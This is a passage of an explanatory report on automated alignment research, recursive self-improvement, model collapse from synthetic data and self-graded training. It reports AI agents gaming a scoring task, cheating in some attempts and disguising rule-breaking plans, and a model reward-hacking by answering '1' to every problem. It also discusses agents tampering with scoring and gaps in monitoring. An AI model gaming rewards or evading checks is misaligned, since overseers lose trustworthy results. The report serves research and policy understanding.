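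Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, describes the first. The task was to train a strong model using guidance from a much weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future system smarter than they are.

The score is the fraction of the gap between the two models that training closes. For example, suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model could reach 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% after learning from the weak model's answers, it has closed 15 of the 20 percentage points, so the score is 0.75.

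Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, running their own experiments and sharing results in a forum. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

Their best method, developed on chat tasks, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so other ideas may still work at that scale.

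The agents also tried to game the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak model. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

The researchers could compute the score because they had the correct answers, but people overseeing a system smarter than themselves would often not have them.

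The second project, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered a wider range of problems. It addressed ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to obey harmful requests). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

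An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate evaluator scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark hidden from the agents and with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

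For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

The conditions of that comparison favoured the agents. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably contributed to it. The study therefore doesn't present this as a direct comparison. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

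One part of the study resembles a self-improvement loop. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best solution used only 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

However, the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and Sonnet 5 chose its solution using the same Petri audit that produced the final score, so the result may overstate how well the training would work in other situations.

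The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of the cheating involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise plans that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

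### Goals that no test captures

Both projects gave the agents a score to improve, but much of alignment research has no such score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. They are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

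Deciding whether a powerful system is safe to use involves several such tasks. Researchers can't safely give the system a chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does, so they have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how well the results predict its behaviour in real use.

Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent tried to sabotage the work. Training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to people, so the remaining mistakes are likely to be the ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people rarely would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it.

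Passing many safety tests could also create false confidence if the tests share a flaw. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If one AI model designed all three around the same false assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%. In a self-improvement loop, the mistake could spread, because a system that wrongly passed its assessment would help to assess the next one.

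Bowkis and colleagues accept that human safety research also contains undetected errors. They give reasons to expect automated research to be worse, but they don't measure the difference. The two Anthropic projects can't show whether it is worse either, because both used tasks with a measurable score.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that alignment could fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get, even if automated safety research keeps improving alignment. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took only half an hour. But some failures may appear only after a system has worked for days, and researchers would need many long runs to study them.

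### What the "self" in self-improvement leaves out

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that AI is close to running the self-improvement loop alone. He asks what exactly the "self" is. In his view, a loop needs something to produce the evaluator's signal and something that can change it, and a model can't yet generate equally good signals for every part of its own design.

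He accepts that models have improved at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but this doesn't show that they have gained the other abilities they would need to keep improving themselves. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker until only noise remains. A loop needs varied input to avoid this, and agents that are all copies of one model may not provide it.

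Anthropic's projects partly support Salvaggio's argument. In the April project, agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress unless each was given a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Even without these suggestions, agents reached almost three times the human score. In the August study, agents that explored a wider range of ideas did no better. Both projects gave the agents an outside score, so neither tested the closed loop that Salvaggio describes.

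His objection is stronger against fully autonomous self-improvement than against the argument from speed. Even if people had to choose every goal and test, a company could build models faster than anyone could review them. But people who control the goals and tests can also decide when the next round begins.

### Putting gates in the loop

A gate is a condition that a system has to meet before development continues. In the invented example, the company could keep each new model from working on its successor until the 8-week review was over, so that no review would come too late.

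An eight-week review would cause a proportionally larger delay as development got faster. It would extend a 26-week cycle to 34 weeks, about a third longer, and a 6-week cycle to 14 weeks, more than twice as long. The companies with the shortest cycles would therefore have the most to gain from skipping the review.

In 2026, several groups proposed ways to control the pace of AI development. Ord lists possible restrictions, including monthly limits on capability gains, compulsory pauses at certain capability levels, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the inspectors that the US nuclear regulator assigns to power plants. They also suggest that governments prepare ways to pause specific AI research at data centres, and that companies run some automated research on networks with no outside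 connection.

Other proposals aim to be useful despite uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that the think tank IFP has published 23 "low-regret" ideas for dealing with automated AI research. Sarma and colleagues also favour policies that would work across a range of plausible futures.

Safety tests required only at public release would come too late, because companies use new models internally first. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the EU's AI Act and leading AI companies' own statements treat AI that builds better AI as a key concern. Yet Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of such AI or don't specify what companies must report. The tests may also be unreliable, since Anthropic's own audits missed severe misalignment.

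Slowing down also has risks. Chan and colleagues warn policymakers that governments could misuse the power to restrict AI research, and that "delayed progress" has its own downsides. A government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except one it favoured. Faster AI progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so a delay could lead to deaths that earlier cures would have prevented.

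A company or country that paused alone might lose its lead to a less careful rival. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways to check that others are keeping to any agreement.

A gate that barred new models from all internal work could even slow down safety research. A narrower gate could let a new model work on safety under close supervision but not help train its successor. But the two kinds of work would be hard to separate, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better AI researcher.

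## Experiments on training with model-generated data

A self-improving system learns partly from material that earlier versions wrote, and mistakes in that material could build up from one round to the next. This could undermine the argument from speed, which depends on each new system being better than the last. Since 2023, researchers have trained models on the output of other models over repeated rounds to test whether mistakes build up.

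### Why developers use synthetic data, and how they make it

Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) describes synthetic data as a tempting answer to an approaching shortage of training text. Examples written by experts are also expensive, and Yang and colleagues add that experts' feedback may no longer teach a model much once it is about as good as they are.

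A developer can prompt a model for new problems with worked solutions, have it rewrite existing documents, or let several models converse. An agent can also run code or use other tools and record the results, which adds information the model didn't have.

Developers then filter the data, as the company in the software example did when it kept only the repairs that passed its tests. If there is no such test, another model can grade the data.

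Models can also select training text from the web. For the FineWeb-Edu dataset, a Llama model rated web pages for educational value, and a smaller program learned from the ratings which pages to keep. Yang and colleagues report that models trained on the selected pages scored 12% higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than models trained on unfiltered pages. Because the Llama model didn't write the pages, its mistakes could affect which ones were kept but not their text.

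### How errors build up

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when models train, generation after generation, on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace it to three sources of error:

- Finite samples: any dataset leaves something out, and the next model can't learn what its data lack. This is the main source.
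- Limited models: if the real data form two separate clusters and the model can draw only one bell curve, it will put many points in the empty middle, however much data it has.
- Imperfect training: the learning procedure may miss the best available fit, even with unlimited data and a flexible model.

When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare cases disappear first. If each generation learns from 1,000 examples and reproduces their proportions exactly, sampling is the only source of error. A case with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 then has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of not appearing in the sample, while a case with a frequency of 1 in 10 will almost certainly appear. Once a case is missing from the data, the next model gives it zero probability, so it can't reappear in later generations.

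If this process runs long enough, only one case is left. Each case's chance of being the one left equals its original frequency, so the 1-in-1,000 case has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases "early" collapse. In "late" collapse, the model's output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

### The bell-curve example

The simplest case to calculate is a bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (a measure of spread). We draw n samples from the curve, fit a new curve to them, and repeat the process with each new curve.

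One way to estimate the variance is to add up the squared distances from the samples' own mean and divide by n. The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is a little too small on average:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With 100 samples a round, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round. It falls to about 37% of the original after 100 rounds (0.99^100) and below 1% after 500. Larger samples slow the process. With 1,000 samples a round, about 90% would remain after 100 rounds.

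Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead, which makes the variance estimate right on average, but the curve still collapses. Random rises and falls of the same percentage don't cancel out. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value. The variance therefore shrinks in a typical run, but it grows in a few runs, which keeps the average up. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, with this corrected estimate, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. Nothing corrects the shrinkage, because the loop receives no new real data and no checker rejects bad samples.

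### The 2024 language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which had 125 million weights and was tiny even at the time. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles split into blocks of 64 tokens, then had it generate the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it generate another, and repeated the process.

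The paper measures performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. OPT-125m scored 115 before training on the articles and 34 afterwards. Later generations that learned only from artificial text, with no checker, did worse. The paper describes the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points or that it rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

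The damage is easier to see in the generated text. After a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with remarks on architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Repetition was only a symptom of the damage, since perplexity doubled compared with the original when the researchers penalised it.

Generating the training text with beam search may have sped up the collapse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it tends to drop unusual phrasing before the next model can learn it.

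### Replacing old data or adding to it

A version of this work had circulated since 2023, and Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in April 2024 with *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They pointed out that most studies of collapse assumed that each model's output replaces all earlier data. On the internet, new text is added to the text already there.

Researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size to train the next one. Error on test stories rose over the rounds for every model when the next model learned only from the newest collection, but stayed level or fell when it learned from every collection so far, including the original. When only the newest collection was used, error rose faster if the models generated text with less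 randomness, which fits the suspicion about beam search.

The models trained on accumulated data also had more data, which might have explained the difference. In a control experiment, the models whose earlier data was replaced trained on equally large datasets that were entirely synthetic. These models still got worse, though more slowly, so both the amount of data and keeping the earlier data mattered.

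The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "real" data in this experiment were also synthetic. They could still anchor the loop because they were a fixed collection from outside it. Accumulating data worked less well for some kinds of model. In models that generated faces, error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

The bell curve shows why accumulation helps. At round k, the newest samples make up only 1/k of the pool, so their random error moves the fitted mean only 1/k as far. The loss of variance depends on the square of that movement. With 100 samples a round, the losses are 1%, then a quarter of 1%, then a ninth of 1%, and so on. They add up to about 1.6%, however many rounds follow. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, derive the exact limit:

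final expected variance = original variance × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

For n = 100, this is 98.4% of the original, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement, even though only 1% of the pool is real data by round 100.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple prediction model, whose error stays below a fixed ceiling if the data accumulate. Earlier work had shown that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replace old. With the larger, purely synthetic datasets, the error added each round shrinks only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the total error grows without limit, as the generation times did in Ord's example.

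The two papers are therefore compatible. Shumailov and colleagues prove that collapse follows when a loop discards all earlier data, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues reproduce the collapse under that condition. The 2024 experiment with 10% real data was early evidence that keeping some of the earlier data helps prevent it.

Accumulation takes more computation with each generation, because each model trains on more data than the last. Kazdan and colleagues tested a compromise that keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. Error was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off. They also compared replacement with full accumulation on Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion weights, and again only replacement led to collapse. The accumulating loops had no checker, and real data kept them stable.

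### How much synthetic data is harmful

Researchers disagree widely about when training on model-generated data causes collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that even a small proportion can cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress.

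A model that stops improving is a much milder problem than one that becomes useless. Suppose a survey of average height takes 0.1% of its figures from a faulty source that reads 10 cm too high. Collecting more data in the same proportions will never bring the error below 0.01 cm, but the estimate is still excellent. How much such a limit matters for a language model depends on how wrong the synthetic data are, and about what.

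Kazdan and colleagues found that a small amount of synthetic data reduced error when real data were scarce, because it filled gaps. When real data were plentiful, any amount of synthetic data increased error.

According to *Preventing Model Collapse*, current evidence suggests that adding a small, constant proportion of real data doesn't stop collapse, although enough human data can prevent it. The paper calls the behavior of such mixtures a significant unsolved problem. Shumailov and colleagues saw a minor loss with 10% real data, which is consistent with this evidence because their experiment covered only a few generations.

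Drawing synthetic data from more varied sources may also help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), who found that models were more fragile when their synthetic data came from a few sources instead of many. A company that used a single model to write its successor's training data would therefore run a higher risk of this fragility than one that used many.

### What a filter can and can't do

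A checker can also anchor a loop, by deciding which outputs the next model learns from. Suppose a model writes program c with probability p(c), and the filter accepts it with probability r(c). The next model then learns from programs with these probabilities:

q(c) = p(c) × r(c) / Z

Z is the share of all programs that the filter accepts. If 30 of 100 programs are correct, and the filter accepts all 30 and one in ten of the 70 wrong ones, it keeps 30 correct programs and 7 wrong ones. The share of correct programs rises from 30% to 81%. If the filter accepts half the programs regardless of whether they are correct, that share stays at 30%.

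Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, prove the general version of the second case, that a filter equally likely to accept anything the model writes has the same effect as no filter. They worry that a model reviewing its own code could drift into this state, because the reviewer changes along with the writer.

They also show that an AI reviewer can replace human reviewers if its judgements are close enough to theirs. If people would accept at least half of the model's programs on every task, and the AI reviewer's chance of accepting any given program is within 5 percentage points of theirs, at most 10% of the training data would differ from what people would have chosen. If people would accept only a tenth of the programs, the same reviewer error could change up to half the data. AI review is therefore least dependable on hard tasks, where few programs are acceptable.

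Even a perfect filter can't restore outputs the model no longer produces, because q(c) is zero whenever p(c) is zero. Filtering can also speed up the loss of rare cases if it leaves fewer examples for training the next model.

### Code models trained on their own code

*Chasing Shadows* (2025) describes an experiment in which a code model was trained for ten generations, each on the previous generation's output. The loop had no real data or checker to correct it. Perplexity varied more with each generation, a sign of instability, and models trained mainly on synthetic output generalised poorly.

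Song and colleagues added filters to this kind of loop. They put four code models, with 1.1 billion to 7 billion weights, through five rounds. In each round the current model wrote programs, a filter chose 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model further on the chosen ones. They compared no filter with two kinds of review:

- External checks accepted a program if it compiled, meaning that Python could read it as valid code, or if it was long enough and not too repetitive.
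- In self-review, the model scored 20,000 of its own programs, and the best-scoring quarter went into training. The score was either how predictable the model found the code or whether it leaned towards the word "good" or "bad".

The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved problems in two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each kind of review, it lists the version that did best on HumanEval+.

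| Model | Before (HumanEval+ / MBPP+) | No filter | External check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model ended far below its starting point. The researchers conclude that stable training needs external checks, but their results don't favour the external checks they tried. Three of the four models did best on HumanEval+ with self-review, and two did best on MBPP+ with no filter.

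The external checks did change the training data. In the fifth round for Qwen2.5-Coder, 90% of the programs that passed the compile check ran successfully, compared with 33% without a filter and 32% with self-review. But a program can run and still give the wrong answer, and none of the checks tested for that. The experiment therefore shows that weak checks failed to prevent the decline, but it doesn't show whether a good test suite would have prevented it.

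It also doesn't show how much of the damage came from synthetic data. None of the five main set-ups retrained a model on human-written code, so some of the loss may have come from repeated training on a small dataset. In one case, the model's scores for its own code rose while its performance fell. This is the clearest sign of a problem specific to self-review, but errors in a model's own scores can cause trouble in other kinds of training too.

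Training on model-generated data has worked better with stronger checkers. This fits the ranking of evaluators by Chen and colleagues, who regard model collapse as one result of relying on weak evaluators. But training can collapse even with a sound checker, as it did in Lin's work on code.

### What this means for the largest models

Companies that train leading models can avoid the conditions that produce the worst collapse by keeping human text and choosing which synthetic data to add and how much. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, which looks more like accumulation than replacement. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes continued use of human data as the standard remedy. Outsiders can't verify how well each company applies it.

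*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) is more pessimistic, treating collapse as an obstacle to recursive self-improvement that would remain even if a system understood itself perfectly. It relies on Shumailov's and Dohmatob's results, which are strongest for training loops with little or no real data and no check on the generated data. Collapse looks more like an engineering problem than a barrier for a company that keeps its old data and checks new data well.

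Old data can help prevent collapse by keeping a model from forgetting what people already know, but it contains no examples of skills that nobody has. To learn those skills, a model needs a checker that can recognise a good answer without having seen one before. The evidence therefore supports continued self-improvement more in mathematics and programming than in fields where quality is a matter of judgement.

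Faster development would also leave less new human text for each generation of models. If people write at the same pace and the time between generations falls from 26 weeks to 6, each generation gets less than a quarter as much as before. Older text would still be available, but it would not cover recent events.

Mild collapse could also go unnoticed. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that collapse removes rare cases instead of weakening all cases equally, so average measures can miss it. If one kind of software fault made up 0.1% of the company's test set, an agent that lost the ability to repair it would score at most 0.1 percentage points lower, and a small gain elsewhere would hide the loss.

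Language models trained repeatedly on generated data can keep writing fluently after they start getting facts wrong, so a filter that favors polished text would let those errors through. Checking each fact would catch some of them, but generated data can also pass on a model's traits when every example looks harmless.

A company can reduce these risks by testing rare abilities separately and keeping those tests out of the training loop, but only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

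## Experiments on models that grade their own answers

Many tasks have no test suite or answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive, so a company can let the model grade its own answers. The code models that reviewed their own programs used the grades only to choose training examples. Self-rewarding training instead teaches the model to write whatever it would grade highly.

### How a model learns from its own grades

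Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. Each round has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. The same model acts as a judge and scores the answers.
3. Training makes the model prefer the answers that it scored higher.

Suppose a user asks why the sea has tides, and the model scores one of its answers 2 out of 5 and another 5 out of 5. Training makes answers like the second more likely. The updated model then writes and judges the next batch of answers. If training has also made it a better judge, the new scores are more reliable, and the loop is recursive.

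Chen and colleagues call this self-grading method the first widely noted training loop that was truly recursive. They also see it as the origin of a typical failure. Because the same weights generate and grade the answers, a misunderstanding that produces a bad answer can also lead the model to score it highly.

Two newer variants replace the judge with a simple calculation:

- Majority-vote reward: the model attempts a problem many times, and an attempt scores 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 if it doesn't.
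- Confidence reward: an attempt scores higher if the model was surer of each word as it wrote. A model that gives one next word a 95% probability is surer than one that divides its probability among 20 words.

Neither variant needs correct answers to check against, so a developer can apply both to unsolved problems. Majority voting does need answers that a program can compare, so it works for sums but not for essays, since no two essays match.

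### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a model attempts a problem 100 times and gives the right answer 40 times, one particular wrong answer 45 times, and other wrong answers 15 times. The vote rewards only the 45 matching wrong answers.

If each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded wrong answer, they rise from 45:55 to 90:55 after one round and 1440:55 after five. The model then gives that wrong answer 96% of the time and the right one less than 3% of the time. The chance that eight attempts include at least one right answer falls from 98% before training to about 20%, so even a perfect checker would usually have no right answer to pick.

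If the two figures were swapped, the same process would raise the probability of the right answer from 45% to 96%, even though nobody had supplied that answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in general, majority-vote training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not that answer is right.

Developers can add a term to the training objective that keeps the model trying many different answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a term that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority, because it doesn't change how the answers rank from most to least common. It can keep the right answer among the model's attempts, where an outside checker could still find it.

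In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) study a softer reward, in which each attempt earns the share of attempts that agree with it. This reward has a similar limit, since the common wrong answer in the example earns 0.45 and the right one earns 0.40. They measure error as the average gap between the reward an attempt gets and the reward it deserves. The all-or-nothing vote has an error of 0.85 because it misjudges 85 of the 100 attempts. The softer reward has an error of 0.45 if the 15 other attempts are three answers given five times each.

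But when the majority is wrong, the softer reward still gives the wrong answer more than the right one. It also does worse than the all-or-nothing vote when the majority is right, because the vote then makes no errors. After training on competition mathematics, a model scored 27.1% with the softer reward and 33.0% with the vote.

### Rise and fall on mathematics problems

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested how long majority-vote training keeps working. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about 7 billion weights, separately on three problem sets. At each step, the model attempted 16 problems 32 times each and learned from the votes. The researchers compared each run with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the correct answers, and tested every version on competition problems from outside the training sets.

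At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's original accuracy. On two of the problem sets, it matched training with correct answers. On DAPO (17,398 problems), the third and hardest set, its final accuracy was about 75% of that reached by training with correct answers.

Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked after 400 to 600 steps, when the model had seen at most a little over half of the problems. It then fell sharply while the model's reward suddenly rose. By step 1,200, the model was answering every problem with "1", surrounded by meaningless text. Training with correct answers, by contrast, kept producing gradual gains.

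This is reward hacking, because if all 32 attempts give the answer "1", they agree perfectly and earn the highest reward. Agreement was a good proxy for correctness while the model was still working through the problems, but giving the same answer every time was an easier way to earn the reward. Unlike model collapse, this failure came from the reward, which no longer measured correctness.

Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model, also collapsed on DAPO. The smaller model also collapsed on an easier set of 12,000 problems after more than two passes through it, so a short experiment could have shown only the gains.

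Majority voting and confidence rewards seem to fail in different ways. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that confidence rewards concentrate the model's probability on very few tokens. Models that collapsed under majority voting still did about as well as before on coding and general knowledge tests, perhaps because they had learned to insert a false final answer while their reasoning stayed mostly intact. But Shafayat and colleagues' longest run produced meaningless text, which suggests that the reasoning can break down too.

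### Confident mistakes

Tan and colleagues compared several kinds of reward to find the cause of these failures. They trained the same 7-billion-weight model on DAPO and tested it on six sets of competition problems. They also trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 375,000 newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised from the web.

The table gives the average percentage of correct attempts, and then the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in 8 attempts (for competition problems) or 16 (for arithmetic).

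| Source of the reward | Competition problems: average / at least once | Arithmetic: average / at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 / 54.8 | 41.5 / 89.2 |
| Correct answers | 38.9 / 55.5 | 93.2 / 95.5 |
| The model as judge | 13.4 / 22.5 | 48.3 / 70.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 / 47.1 | 57.4 / 60.2 |
| Confidence | 33.7 / 48.3 | 60.4 / 61.5 |

Training a model on its own judgments of its answers cut its accuracy on competition problems by about half. The same method improved accuracy on arithmetic and raised a general-purpose model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects, from 48.7% to 52.8%. Majority voting and confidence rewards raised average accuracy in both columns of the table, but on arithmetic they fell far short of rewards based on correct answers.

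The researchers then corrected some of the majority-vote rewards on arithmetic during training. With no corrections, final accuracy was 57.6%. When they removed a random 10% of the rewards given to wrong answers, accuracy rose to 66.6%. Removing half of them gave 83.1%, and removing all of them gave 96.0%. Restoring all the missing rewards for right answers gave only 74.8%.

False rewards do more harm than missed ones because they teach the model to repeat mistakes, while missed rewards mainly slow its learning of right answers. Self-grading also gives false rewards where they are hardest to undo. If 90% of the model's attempts share a mistake, a majority vote rewards all of those attempts, and the next version makes the mistake even more often.

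Tan and colleagues also deliberately added errors to correct rewards. Errors related to the model's own predictions did considerably more harm than the same amount of unrelated error. A careless human grader may therefore be safer than an equally inaccurate model that grades itself, because the human's mistakes don't all push the model in the same direction.

### Bringing out abilities the model already has

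Self-grading can work because a model's right attempts tend to reach the same answer, while its wrong ones often differ. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and each of 14 wrong answers 5% of the time. Most of its attempts are wrong, but over many attempts the right answer is the most common, so the model can learn more from a vote among them than from a single attempt.

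Training a model on its own majority vote can raise average accuracy even if the vote is often wrong. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems, the most common answer is right and appears in 45% of attempts. On the other 40, the most common answer is wrong, and the right one appears in 30% of attempts. Average accuracy is 39%. If training made the model always give its most common answer, accuracy would rise to 60%, but the model would never solve the other 40 problems, which it used to get right in 30% of attempts.

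The arithmetic results fit this pattern. Before training, the small model solved 89.2% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, but only 41.5% of its attempts were correct. After majority-vote training, it solved 60.2% of problems at least once, and 57.4% of its attempts were correct. The model had become more consistent, but it no longer solved many problems that it could previously solve with enough attempts.

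Work cited by Chen and colleagues supports the view that self-grading mostly brings out abilities a model already has. One method, LaTRO, uses the model's own probabilities as its reward. Its developers say it draws out reasoning abilities that the original model had but didn't show. Jiang and colleagues found a pattern inside language models that tracks whether an attempt is going well, so a model may hold information about its chances of success that it doesn't express in its answers.

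The same may be true of some training with correct answers. On competition problems, this training raised average accuracy by 13 points but barely changed the share of problems solved at least once. On arithmetic, it raised that share from 89.2% to 95.5%, which suggests that outside information can also extend what a model can do.

One result suggests that self-grading can sometimes also improve a model's majority vote slightly. Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on the test problems without the answers. Its majority vote became somewhat more accurate than the original model's, so training had corrected some of the most common answers. The gains were limited and soon levelled off.

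Making a model more reliable is still useful. An agent that must complete ten steps in a row succeeds 35% of the time if each step works 90% of the time, and 82% if each works 98%. But a loop that only makes a model more consistent stops helping once the model nearly always gives the same answer to a given problem. To improve the model further, the loop would need new problems, new information or a better evaluator.

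### Judges with a preference for their own style

Open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or writing a report, usually need a judge because a program can't grade them by counting matching answers. Zheng and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that AI judges agree with people about 80% of the time. The judges also tend to favour longer answers, answers shown in a particular position, and their own answers.

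An 80% agreement rate could be good enough if the disagreements were random, but they may be biased. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, training on its choices makes answers longer. If the next version has the same bias, answers can keep getting longer over many rounds.

Revision can also pull text towards a model's own style. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions made the text more like what the revising model would have written. They mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, while gains in faithfulness to the original's meaning were smaller and less consistent.

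Huang and colleagues found that language models mostly can't correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to do so can make their answers worse. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, then on review changes a fifth of the right answers to wrong ones and corrects a fifth of the wrong ones. It loses 12 right answers and gains 8, so its score falls to 56.

Voting avoids part of this problem because it compares separate attempts, whereas a model that reviews a single attempt can repeat the assumption that caused the mistake. Self-correction works better with explicit requirements, such as a word limit, because the model can check them directly. According to Chen and colleagues, almost all new systems base their corrections on something outside the model, such as a program's output or a retrieved document.

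### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, which preserves the gains but ends the self-improvement loop. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used the correct answers to those problems to find when accuracy peaked. The model at that point was also close to its best on the other tests.

Fixing the grades in advance also prevented the decline. The researchers had the original model vote once on every problem, then trained on the stored results. Accuracy was about as high as with votes that changed during training, so constantly updating the evaluator had added risk without much benefit. However, stored grades can't improve as the model does.

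Training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed reward hacking. The model made three passes through these problems, about 1,100 steps, without collapsing. It ended up about as accurate as a model trained on the full set with correct answers. The researchers could identify the easy problems without an answer key by choosing those on which the original model's answers agreed most often. They warn that longer training could still lead to collapse. It would also be hard to teach a model new skills using only problems that are already easy for it.

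Another approach makes grades depend less on a single model or a single wording of the problem. *Co-rewarding* compares answers across reworded versions of a question, and can use a teacher model that changes more slowly than the model in training. In Tan and colleagues' tests on competition problems, it scored 35.3%, compared with 33.0% for an ordinary majority vote.

Their own method trains two copies of a model on different problems, pools the copies' answers, gives less weight to majorities that the copies don't firmly support, and merges the copies into one model at the end. It scored 37.5%, close to the 38.9% achieved with correct answers. On arithmetic, pooling the votes of four copies alone raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6%. The other refinements raised it to 71.5%, still far below the 93.2% achieved with correct answers.

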